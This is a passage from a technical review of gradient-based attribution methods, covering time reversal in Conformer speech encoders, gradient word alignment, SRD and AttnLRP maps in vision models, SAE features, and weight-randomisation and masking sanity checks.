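Within a block, only self-attention can carry a frame's content from one end of a recording to the other. The block then adds the self-attention output to the existing features at each position, which should preserve the original order. In block 10, however, the self-attention output was much larger than the existing features. For one example recording, its mean L2 norm was 60, compared with 23 for the existing features, 13 for the convolution output and 15 for the output of the second feed-forward network.

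Every Conformer block also ends by applying layer normalisation to the whole sum, so no path of plain additions runs from the encoder's input to its output. Schmitt and colleagues say this step removes all the original frame-by-frame information, which seems too strong. Normalisation rescales the sum as a whole and cannot pick out one part of it. If the four contributions were at right angles, the existing features would still make up about 12 per cent of the sum's squared length. The grid at block 10 supports only the weaker conclusion that the later blocks and the decoder make almost no use of the copy in the original order.

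Schmitt and colleagues expect reversal to be harder in a standard transformer with a direct residual path, but did not test this. Their argument fits transformers that normalise only the input to each sublayer, whereas the original transformer and BERT normalise after every residual addition.

Stooke, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2025) trained encoders to rearrange time on purpose. In *Aligner-Encoders*, the decoder takes one label from each frame, starting at the first, so the encoder has to move the content of every label to the front. In a 17-layer Conformer encoder, most of this movement happened within a single layer. A model trained on audio played backwards learned the reversed arrangement and did about as well on recordings no longer than those in training.

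Stooke and colleagues located the change by freezing the lower layers and training a new recogniser on top of them for each depth they examined. This takes far more computation than a few backward passes. It also shows what a new network can extract from a layer, whereas the gradient shows what the existing network depends on.

### How training produced the reversal

Schmitt and colleagues trace the fault to the first few epochs of training. The decoder initially attends only to the first few frames for every label, probably because silence or padding makes them easy to recognise. The choice of frame hardly matters for prediction at this stage. When they forced the decoder to attend only to the central frame, the training loss after one epoch was 6.30, compared with 6.29 normally.

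At this stage, the decoder predicts text mostly from earlier text, and any summary of the recording helps a little. Self-attention provides one by gathering information from across the recording into the first frame. Around the eighth epoch, the decoder begins to use another frame, which happens to be near the end, and self-attention fills that frame with the first label. The easiest place for the second label is an adjacent frame. The remaining labels follow one by one, and by the tenth epoch the order is reversed.

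This account fits the plots of attention over time, although the plots alone cannot prove each step. The encoder reversed time with 12 of 13 random seeds, and in two of those 12 cases it also shuffled some segments. Leaving out training examples with more than 75 labels prevented the reversal.

### Word errors and remedies

The reversed models still worked, but they made more mistakes. These are the word error rates on the harder recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks:

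| Training | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy, reversed (best seed) | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| No remedy, not reversed | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| CTC loss added | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Self-attention disabled for the first epoch | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Both remedies | 5.7% | 5.5% |

The first row understates how much reversal can raise the error rate because it shows the best reversed model. On the development set, the reversed models' error rates ranged from 6.8 to 21.6 per cent.

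Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains the encoder to predict a label or a blank at each frame, with the labels in the same order as the text. A reversed encoder cannot do this, and Schmitt and colleagues never saw a reversal when they added a CTC loss. Many speech toolkits add a CTC loss by default, which may be why nobody had reported the reversal.

The second remedy, making each frame attend only to itself during the first epoch, also sped up learning. After 12 epochs the training loss was 0.45, compared with 0.56 with CTC and 0.83 with neither remedy. Forcing the decoder to attend to the central frame for the first epoch also prevented the reversal, but the researchers say this needs more experiments. The remedies clearly help compared with a reversed model, but the differences among the four models that were not reversed are too small to rank the remedies.

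### Timing words with the same gradients

Programs often need to know when each word was spoken, for example to time subtitles, and many estimate this from cross-attention weights. This fails if the encoder has moved information about the words to different positions. Even for ordinary encoders, Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* that cross-attention captures only about half of what matters in the input. They based this on correlations between the weights and maps made by masking parts of the audio, so "half" is not a literal share.

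Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, had already used saliency to match words between languages. Schmitt and colleagues did something similar for speech by following each label's gradient to the encoder's input, where the frames are still in order. They first apply a softmax over time to each row of the grid. Since the grid holds logarithms of norms, this gives

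$$\frac{e^{G_{s,t}}}{\sum_{t'} e^{G_{s,t'}}} = \frac{\lVert g_{s,t} \rVert_2}{\sum_{t'} \lVert g_{s,t'} \rVert_2}$$

where $g_{s,t}$ is the gradient of label $s$ at frame $t$. This is the same kind of share that Brunner and colleagues computed for BERT, and it makes bright and dim rows comparable. A search then assigns each frame either a label or a blank, keeping the labels in order, so that the logarithms of the shares add up to the highest possible total. A blank has a fixed score of −4 for 60-millisecond frames, equivalent to a share of 1.8 per cent.

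They compared the resulting word boundaries with those from an older type of recogniser based on Gaussian mixtures. CTC models provided a second comparison, including a phoneme-based one from Raissi, Lüscher and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Label Topology and Training Criterion on ASR Performance*. The mean errors, in milliseconds, were:

| Source of the alignment | Frame spacing | Word boundaries | Word centres |
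|---|---|---|---|
| CTC, phonemes (Raissi and colleagues) | 40 | 38 | – |
| CTC, about 1,000 word pieces | 60 | 83 | 61 |
| CTC, about 10,000 word pieces | 60 | 312 | 306 |
| Gradients, normal encoder | 10 | 56 | 43 |
| Gradients, normal encoder | 60 | 61 | 50 |
| Gradients, reversed encoder | 10 | 72 | 53 |
| Gradients, reversed encoder | 60 | 75 | 61 |

With a normal encoder, the gradients beat both CTC models that use word pieces. With a reversed encoder and 60-millisecond frames, they beat the better of the two by only 8 milliseconds at word boundaries and not at all at word centres. They still gave the right times, even though this model's cross-attention runs backwards.

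The phoneme-based CTC model has the smallest error, but the comparison is not exact. Raissi and colleagues measured it on the whole training set, and their model used the same audio features as the reference. The other results come from a random 10-hour subset of the training data, so they do not show how well the method times words in new recordings. The reference was also produced by another program, not by human annotators.

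### Later tests on other recognisers

Yeh, Meng and Tang (2025), in *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner*, tried a version of the method on OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, taking gradients at the encoder's output. They counted a predicted word ending as correct if it fell within 50 milliseconds of the true time. On TIMIT, a set of recordings with hand-marked speech sounds, the F1 score (which combines missed and false boundaries) was 63.2 for the gradients and 80.7 for a selected set of attention heads. But the attention method used single characters, while the gradient method used word pieces. When attention also used word pieces, averaging the heads in the upper half of the decoder scored 64.0, almost the same as the gradients. On two other datasets the gradients were still behind, by 2.6 and 9.1 points.

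*Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model* (2026) tests the idea on 16 models and finds usable word times for all of them. The gradients are usually somewhat less accurate than a model's own alignment when that alignment is good, and more accurate when it is poor. But the gap can be large. For OWLS on spontaneous speech, the gradient error was about 170 milliseconds with the best settings, compared with about 50 milliseconds for cross-attention.

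The same paper compares ways of reducing the gradient to one number per frame. The choice of norm changes the error by only a few milliseconds, but the plain signed sum is clearly worse, perhaps because derivatives of opposite sign cancel. Multiplying the gradient by the input changes the error by about 1 to 3 milliseconds, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. How silence is handled matters more, because gradients do not vanish there. With Whisper, fixed blank scores gave errors between 65 and 129 milliseconds, and a blank score that adapts to the loudness of the audio reduced the error to about 53.

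The best layer is not always the input. In Whisper, the error fell from 53 milliseconds at the input to 39 three quarters of the way through the encoder. A streaming Conformer, which transcribes while the person is still speaking, showed a different pattern:

| Gradient taken at | Mean boundary error (ms) | Average shift (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio features | 158 | 80 early |
| A quarter of the way through the encoder | 145 | 33 early |
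| Halfway | 146 | 73 late |
| Three quarters | 229 | 196 late |
| Encoder output | 305 | 274 late |

The grids again show the timing changing inside the encoder, but here the change builds up over many layers instead of happening in one block. The early boundaries at the input are also evidence against Schmitt and colleagues' claim that input gradients cannot show such shifts when a model performs reasonably well.

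Computing these gradients takes one backward pass per label. For each second of audio, the largest Whisper model needed 24 milliseconds for the forward pass and another 277 for the backward passes. *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model* therefore recommends the gradients for analysing models rather than as a practical way to time words.

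## Input evidence for single feature vectors in vision models

A position in a vision transformer, like a frame in a speech encoder, can hold information from a distant part of the input. An averaged receptive field map can't show where that information came from in a particular photograph. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) make a separate map for each feature vector in each image and argue against using plain gradients to make these maps.

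### One vector in one image

A feature vector here is the list of all channel values at one position of a layer. Its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF) scores every pixel or patch of one image by how much it contributed to the vector, or to a single feature computed from the vector. Unlike the usual ERF, an iERF can start from any position and is not averaged over images. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, a vector at the cat's ear and a vector at the dog's nose have separate iERFs.

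The definition doesn't specify a scoring method, so a gradient would satisfy it. Kim, Han and Kwak instead use one method for convolutional networks and another for transformers. They also use the maps to label feature vectors, which are only lists of numbers. The maps of similar vectors from many images can show what those vectors have in common. To collect examples, they take one vector from each of 50,000 images at every layer, favouring positions that contribute more to the network's output so that sky and grass do not dominate the collection.

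### Splitting a vector into shares

The method for convolutional networks is Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), which Han, Kim and Kwak (2024), in *Respect the model*, introduced. A convolution adds up contributions from several positions in the layer below. Before the activation function, the vector at one position is therefore a sum, $v = \sum_i \hat v_i$, where $\hat v_i$ is the part that comes from position $i$. The share of position $i$ is

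$$\mu_i = \frac{\langle \hat v_i, v \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

The inner product in the numerator is large if the contribution is long and points in the same direction as $v$. The shares add up to one because the contributions add up to $v$.

The central position of the three-input network has two contributions. For $x = (1, 2, 4)$, its vector is $v = (3, 1)$, with a squared length of 10:

| Frame | Loudness | Contribution | Inner product with (3, 1) | Share |
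|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2) | 8 | 0.8 |

At position 3, frame 2 has a share of 0.2 and frame 3 a share of 0.8. SRD computes the shares for the next layer by multiplying shares along each path and adding the paths. If a vector in that layer gets half of its total from position 2 and half from position 3, its map over the three frames is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which again adds up to one.

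A share can also be negative. If (3, 1) were the sum of (4, 2) and (−1, −1), the shares would be 1.4 and −0.4.

### What a share measures that a derivative does not

The mean absolute derivative at the central position is 1 for both frames, but their shares differ by a factor of four because a share measures how much a frame contributes to the vector at the input's actual magnitude. If frame 1 were silent, its share would be zero, although making it slightly louder would still change both features.

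For one layer without a bias, SRD is gradient times input with $v/\lVert v\rVert^2$ as the starting signal. In the example, this signal is (0.3, 0.1). The backward pass gives (0.2, 0.4, 0), and multiplying by the loudness of each frame gives the shares, (0.2, 0.8, 0).

The two methods diverge over several layers because SRD assumes that a vector passes on all its sources in the same proportions. Suppose pixel P contributes (10, 0) to a hidden vector and pixel Q contributes (0, 1), so the vector is (10, 1). SRD gives P a share of 100/101, or 99 per cent. If the next layer uses only the second channel, its output depends entirely on Q, but SRD still attributes 99 per cent of it to P. Backpropagation correctly gives P a derivative of zero. Treating each channel separately would avoid this error, but *Respect the model* notes that this reduces SRD to an older method, LRP-0, and rejects it because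 its maps are very noisy. Mixing the channels probably helps make SRD's maps look clean, but it also discards information about which channel the next layer uses.

How to attribute the bias is also a matter of convention. SRD divides the bias among the positions in the layer below in proportion to the lengths of their vectors, although the network adds the same value whatever the input.

SRD also counts features that the activation function then sets to zero. If a vector is (3, −4) before a ReLU, the second feature becomes zero, yet it makes up 16/25 of the squared length that determines the shares. To defend this, Han, Kim and Kwak ran an image through a classifier, recorded which ReLUs were on and which values the max-pooling layers selected, and then ran a blank image with both held fixed. With this procedure, ResNet-50 classified 56.9 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly,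 compared with 74.4 per cent normally and 0.1 per cent for guessing.

The on/off pattern evidently carries a great deal of information. But the experiment does not show that inactive features add anything, because knowing which features are off is enough to work out which are on. The better argument for counting inactive features is that a plain gradient ignores whatever keeps a ReLU off, even if a moderate change to the input would switch it on.

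### Gradients return in the class map

To explain a class score, SRD adds up the iERFs of all the vectors in the last convolutional layer, and each vector needs a weight. Kim, Han and Kwak take these weights from Grad-CAM. If $\Phi_i^c$ is the Grad-CAM value for class $c$ at position $i$, before any ReLU, and there are $K$ classes, the weight is

$$\max\Big(0,\; \Phi_i^c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} \Phi_i^{c'}\Big)$$

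Subtracting the average over classes lowers the weight of positions that support every class equally. Keeping only the positive part then removes positions that favour other classes.

The class map therefore depends on gradients, and its Grad-CAM weights account for much of how well it locates objects. In VGG-16, 49.0 per cent of the map's positive attribution fell on the object when the weights were unmodified Grad-CAM values. Subtracting the average from the weights lowered this to 40.4 per cent, and then setting negative weights to zero raised it to 56.1 per cent. Fidelity, a measure of whether the map matches the network's behaviour, stayed close to 0.07 in all three cases.

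### Testing the case against plain gradients

Kim, Han and Kwak argue that gradient maps are noisy, easy to manipulate and often dependent on the activation function. *Respect the model* adds the familiar objection that a network doesn't use gradients when it classifies an image. That is true, but it doesn't make the gradient less accurate as a measure of sensitivity.

The main experiment uses 752 photographs with outlined objects. To measure fidelity, the researchers set 200 random pixels to zero and correlated the fall in the class score with the total attribution of those pixels. To measure sensitivity to noise, they made small random changes to the image and recorded how much the map changed relative to the size of those changes, with lower values being better.

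| Map | Grid | Fidelity, VGG-16 | Fidelity, ResNet-50 | Noise sensitivity, VGG-16 | Noise sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 224×224 | 0.093 | 0.063 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| Guided backpropagation | 224×224 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| SRD | 224×224 | 0.069 | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| Grad-CAM | 7×7 | 0.175 | 0.128 | 0.583 | 0.757 |
| LayerCAM | 28×28 | 0.199 | 0.135 | 0.423 | 0.486 |
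| SRD | 28×28 | 0.206 | 0.142 | 0.406 | 0.375 |

At full resolution, the plain gradient has higher fidelity than SRD in VGG-16 and lower fidelity in ResNet-50. SRD scores best on the 28×28 grid, where it is only slightly ahead of LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each position by its own gradient. All the correlations are weak, and grid size seems to matter more than the choice between shares and gradients.

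SRD responds much less to noise than the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation is almost as steady as SRD, but its fidelity is close to zero. A map that never changed would get a perfect score for steadiness, so steadiness is useful only if the map is also faithful.

The manipulation test has a similar limitation. The researchers took 100 random pairs of ImageNet images and altered one image in each pair until its map resembled the other's, while keeping VGG-16's output nearly the same. No colour value could change by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Among the full-resolution methods they tested, SRD's maps stayed most similar to the originals, in both structure and pixel-by-pixel correlation. However, the researchers set all of SRD's class weights to 1 for this test, to exclude the influence of other methods. This isolates the shares well, but it makes the map the same for every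 class. The test therefore does not show that the class maps in the table, which depend on Grad-CAM's gradients, are equally hard to manipulate.

The evidence about activation functions is weaker still. Kim, Han and Kwak trained six versions of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, each with a different activation function. SRD had the highest fidelity in all six, but its scores ranged from 0.065 to 0.214, so its fidelity also depends on the activation function. The comparison left out plain gradients but included FullGrad, which combines gradients with respect to the input and to the network's biases. FullGrad nearly matched SRD for two of the functions, scoring 0.209 against 0.214 with ELU and 0.107 against 0.115 with tanh.

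### AttnLRP for transformers

SRD relies on a layer being a sum of fixed linear contributions. Self-attention weights depend on the input, so Kim, Han and Kwak switch to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), a layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) method. LRP methods start with the value of the chosen output or feature, called relevance, and work backward, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. The total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

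AttnLRP has a rule for each kind of operation:

| Operation | What happens to the relevance |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Each term receives relevance in proportion to its size and sign |
| Activation function | The relevance passes through unchanged |
| Product of two numbers | Each number receives half |
| Softmax | A linear approximation divides it, and a constant term absorbs the rest |
| Division in layer normalisation | The relevance passes through unchanged, as if the divisor were fixed |

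For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 and the product has a relevance of 2, the weight and the value each receive a relevance of 1. The weight's relevance then passes back through the softmax to the features that determined the weight, so the map reflects why the network attended to a patch.

The calculation takes about as long as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) implements it by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, computed by changing only the local derivatives at certain operations. The method for transformers is therefore closer to a gradient than the criticism of gradients suggests.

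Deletion tests strongly favour AttnLRP. Achtibat and colleagues removed image patches from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area is better. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the area was 0.80 for gradient times input, 1.54 for integrated gradients and 6.19 for AttnLRP. Little of this advantage came from AttnLRP's rule for attention. An earlier LRP method that treats the attention weights as constants scored 2.53 on its own and 6.06 with the noise-reducing rule that AttnLRP uses for weighted sums in vision models.

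Unlike gradients, LRP relevances can depend on how a programmer writes the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the relevances are (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). The gradient is (12, 8, 6) both times, and removing any one input lowers the output by 24. SRD has a similar problem. In the example with pixels P and Q, all the values are positive, so removing the ReLU between the two layers would not change the output. But SRD would then treat the layers as one step, and Q's share would rise from 1 per cent to 100 per cent.

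You and colleagues also compared relevance with the effect of removing each token from BERT's input. On film-review sentences, the average correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the older method with constant attention weights, although AttnLRP did slightly better when they removed many tokens in order. These results come from a language model and may not carry over to images. *Revisiting LRP* argues that such methods also lose some relevance because they ignore the positional encodings that give a transformer each token's position.

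### One number per patch

AttnLRP gives every patch a relevance value for each channel, and Kim, Han and Kwak reduce these to one number per patch with an L2 norm. The norm discards the sign of the relevance and the guarantee that the total is preserved. A patch that strongly suppresses a feature can therefore look like evidence for it.

This fits poorly with an argument in the same paper's appendix, which compares two vectors of relevance scores, (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4). The signed sum ranks the second higher, at 0.8 against 0, while the sum of absolute values and the sum of positive parts both rank the first higher. The paper concludes that relevance for separate channels does not determine a score for the whole vector, and presents SRD as a way to avoid choosing how to combine the channels. For transformers, though, the map still depends on such a choice. It uses the L2 norm, which is 1.41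 for the first vector and 0.57 for the second, so it ranks the two vectors in the same order as the sum of absolute values.

### Features that are active in the wrong place

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express a layer's feature vectors as combinations of a few active features from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable thing, such as an object part or a texture. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains an SAE on a vision transformer's feature vectors for randomly chosen patches.

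Researchers often interpret an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies transformers that generate images, still does this by cropping each image around the position where the feature is strongest. But self-attention can bring in the decisive information from other positions, as it does with words in BERT.

Kim, Han and Kwak start AttnLRP from the SAE feature instead and trace it back to the image. One feature, which they call "Despair", was most active on an empty patch of floor, but its map highlighted spilled pills. Another was active at seemingly arbitrary places, but its maps highlighted three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in a second, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they named it "Three". The approach also works for the class token, which summarises the whole image and has no location in it.

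SAE features are also convenient targets for ordinary gradients. While a feature is active, its value is a weighted sum of the layer's channels plus a constant, so backpropagation can start from the SAE's weights for that feature, without averaging over unrelated channels.

To compare the options, the researchers trained a separate SAE on 500 million patches for each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with text. Starting from a blank image, they inserted patches in each method's order of importance and recorded how quickly the feature became active again. Patches that AttnLRP ranked highest restored the activation fastest, with integrated gradients close behind. Maps that traced the feature back to the image generally beat the ranking by activation alone. This is good evidence that the location of an activation can be a poor guide to its source, though a mostly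 blank image is very different from the images used to train the network.

Most features do not have this problem. For an earlier version of *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. The mismatch was most common at layer 22, where about 14 per cent of these features had active patches in a different place from the evidence. Before layer 9 such features were rare, and all of them belonged to the class token. The researchers acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

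The feature names are less certain than the attribution maps. According to the 2025 paper, "Despair" is active only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. A map that highlights both is consistent with this, but also with a feature that responds to either one. Removing the pills and the face separately, in many images, would distinguish these two possibilities.

### Integrated gradients between layers

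The last part of *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* studies how features in one layer build features in a later one. At each layer of ResNet-50, the researchers cluster similar feature vectors and call each cluster's centre a concept. They describe each vector as a combination of a few concepts, each with a coefficient for its strength. Clustering reconstructed the vectors more accurately than SAEs did at most of the layers tested.

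An attribution method then ranks the earlier layer's concepts by their influence on a chosen concept in the later layer. To check the ranking, the researchers set the coefficients of the top-ranked concepts to zero, ran only the part of the network between the two layers, and measured how closely any vector in the later layer still pointed in the chosen concept's direction. They also did the reverse, adding concepts one at a time in order of rank. If the ranking is good, this similarity should fall quickly when they delete concepts and rise quickly when they add them.

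Over 100 images, integrated gradients did best in both directions. For each coefficient, it averages the gradient along a path on which all the coefficients grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies that average by the coefficient. The alternatives were gradient times input, LRP, and two methods that compare the input with a baseline, DeepLIFT and SHAP. Inserting concepts in the order given by integrated gradients sometimes raised the similarity above its normal level, because the concepts that work against the target came last.

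The paper avoids plain gradients at the pixels but chose integrated gradients, another gradient method, for its links between layers. The deletion test suits integrated gradients because it sets coefficients to zero, which is where the integration path starts. The test left out plain gradients and SRD, so it doesn't show how they compare. Still, the result suggests that the problem with plain gradients is more that they are taken at a single point than that they are gradients.

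Integrated gradients did far worse in other tests. At the pixels of VGG-16, its fidelity was −0.017, below the plain gradient's 0.093. In a test by You and colleagues on film-review sentences, its correlation with the effect of removing a token was −0.05. Attribution may be easier over the short stretch between two layers because it has fewer non-linear steps. A coefficient of zero also clearly means that the concept is absent, whereas the network can still respond to black as a colour.

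## Checking gradient maps against random weights and masked inputs

Attribution methods rank differently on different tests, so a good score on one test does not prove that a map shows what a network depends on. Researchers mostly either replace the trained weights with random ones and check whether the map changes, or mask parts of the input and check whether the network's output changes when the masked parts are bright on the map.

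### What happened when the weights were random

An edge detector's output can look like a good explanation of a classifier's decision, even though the detector doesn't use the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested which attribution methods had the same weakness. The researchers replaced the weights of trained classifiers, including Inception v3, with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output layer toward the input. After each step, they compared the new attribution map with the original.

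| Map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the class score | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The signs changed, but the magnitudes still resembled the image |

They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. Gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed again, but guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

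The last row of the table depends on whether the reduction keeps signs or takes absolute values. Suppose three pixels have values (0, 1, 5). If the trained network's gradient is (3, 2, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 2, −5). If a random network's gradient is (−1, −2, 2), it gives (0, −2, 10). Both maps rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value, because the image dominates the product, but in opposite orders by signed value.

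A plain gradient avoids the multiplication but can still trace the image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient of that sum is a layer influence map with a starting signal of all ones, and with random weights it looked like the output of an edge detector. For example, if the random weights are −2 and 1, each unit computes ReLU(−2 × left pixel + right pixel). On the pixel row (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5), the result is zero within both flat regions and 3 across the edge. Only the unit at the edge passes a gradient back, so the map is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0). With weights of 2 and 1, every unit would be on and the map would not show the edge.

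### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result for guided backpropagation depends partly on the choice of task. If an image contains only a digit, maps from both a trained and a random network may be right to highlight it. They therefore paired two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the relevant photograph in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. Guided backpropagation therefore evidently depends on the weights. But if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

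Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with how these tests compare maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on how two maps vary together within small patches. SSIM is close to zero for unrelated maps, so a method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score on the randomization test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which probably helps them pass.

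An occlusion test reversed the ranking. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image and measured how much the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The result also depends on the masking method. When Kim, Han and Kwak set random single pixels to zero, guided backpropagation did far worse than plain gradients.

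Randomising from the output downwards also preserves much of the network's behaviour. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the image, and strong features tend to dominate the next layer whatever its weights are. If one feature is ten times as active as another and both feed a unit through random, normally distributed weights, the weaker one makes the larger contribution only about 6 per cent of the time. In a ResNet-34, randomising a layer inside a residual block left the class scores strongly correlated with the originals, because the skip connection goes around that layer. A faithful map should therefore stay much the same too. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

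Researchers still use the test, usually with these limits in mind. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes fixing it by averaging each map over slightly noisy copies of the input, or by measuring how much the map's complexity rises after full randomisation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists the test as a measure of fidelity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the test but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

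*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight-randomisation test only as a supplementary check, and one of its results shows why a failure is hard to interpret. After the researchers randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG-16, maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The method may be insensitive to what the network learned, or its maps may depend mostly on the convolutional layers, which kept their trained weights. Sarpong and Commey call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, but it isn't necessary if the randomised layers have no bearing on the map.

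### An untrained network also has an influence map

Randomising weights from the output downwards doesn't change a layer influence map until the random weights reach the chosen layer, so the right comparison is to randomise the layers from the input up to the chosen layer.

Those layers also shape the class map, because a classifier built on them cannot respond to a pixel that they do not respond to. Binder and colleagues used LRP instead of gradients to trace the summed activations of layer 12 in VGG-16 back to the pixels. Flat areas such as a lake or a lawn received little relevance. They also received little in the class map, whether or not the layers above were random. Binder and colleagues suggest restricting the randomisation test to pixels that the lower layers respond to, which would make a layer influence map part of the test.

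The map still shows structure when the early layers have random weights. An untrained convolutional network already has a bell-shaped effective receptive field, which may grow or shrink during training. The dim border of a whole-layer map also appears without training.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, describes a similar effect in language models. In a model that generates text, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, and with random weights the attention is spread almost evenly over them. Take three tokens and ask how much each contributes to the last position:

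| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of even attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers of even attention | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old features | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

In the second row, the first token gains influence because it also passes through positions 2 and 3. In the third row, the residual connection preserves much of the last token. The resulting profile is U-shaped, even though the network is untrained and the tokens could be any words.

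Chowdhury measured the same U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, using 2,048 tokens of text, and found a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. The U-shape remained after pretraining, and the ratio between its highest and lowest points grew from about 100 to about 1,000. When the text switched to a different document every 300 tokens, the trained model's profile also had sharp peaks at the joins, which the random model's profile lacked. Someone who saw only the trained profile could easily have attributed both the U-shape and the peaks to training.

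The evidence is stronger for the random model than for the trained one. The theory concerns the last hidden state, but the measured gradient starts from the sum of all the vocabulary scores at the last position. Chowdhury argues that this changes only the overall scale, because the effect of a token's position separates from the mixing of features. This is reasonable for random weights, but training can break the separation. Terms in the sum may then cancel and hide the influence of some tokens.

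*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather-forecasting network, is a good template for this comparison. It randomises the weights with five different seeds, then compares the trained network's maps with the random ones, the random ones with each other, and both with the input. A correlation of 0.6 between trained and random maps would be hard to interpret unless we also knew whether the random maps correlate with each other at 0.6 or at 0.95.

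*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The researcher first picks a number to compute from each map, such as the share that falls on the main object. If the trained network's number is higher than all 20 random networks' numbers, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Randomising a single block would narrow down where in the network a pattern arose, and using a partly trained network would narrow down when it arose during training.

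Cosine similarity can make different layer influence maps look alike, because the maps usually contain only positive numbers. The maps (10, 11, 10, 9) and (10, 9, 10, 11) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though their peaks and troughs are swapped. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, while the overlap between the top tenth of patches fell to 0.109, about what chance would give. Rank correlations and overlaps are safer. Scaling each map to the same total first also helps, since random weights can make all the gradients larger or smaller.

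If a trained map matches the untrained ones, training is not needed to explain the pattern. The map may still be correct, because the layer may be less sensitive to the border of the image.

### Blanking out tokens in ten language models

Masking tests the map more directly because it measures the effect of removing part of the input. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* compares gradients with masking in ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The researchers computed gradients from the probability of the predicted next token, not from a hidden layer, and took their L2 norm at each input token. For masking, which they call blank-out, they set one token's embedding to zero, left all positions unchanged and recorded the absolute change in the predicted token's score.

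They averaged both measures over many texts of 256 tokens and scaled each profile to add up to 1. The Wasserstein distance between two profiles is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one into the other, given here as a fraction of the text's length. It averaged 0.06, or about 15 tokens, between the gradient and blank-out profiles, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 across the models. A profile built from attention weights without residual connections was 0.64 away from the blank-out profile on average.

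The gradient and blank-out profiles agree well on which parts of a text matter on average, but this is weak evidence that they agree on any single text. Suppose the gradient profile is (1, 0) and the blank-out profile is (0, 1) for one two-token text, and the reverse for another. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), although the measures disagree completely on each text. The architecture also pushes both profiles towards the same U-shape, whatever the text contains. For single inputs the agreement may be much weaker, like the correlation of about 0.25 between Grad-CAM and occlusion.

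The two measures also track different quantities. A text whose next token is almost certain adds little to the gradient average, as with the speech decoder's confident labels. Blank-out uses the score before the softmax, which can still change a great deal for such a text. Some of the remaining distance may come from this difference rather than from the contrast between small changes and deletions.

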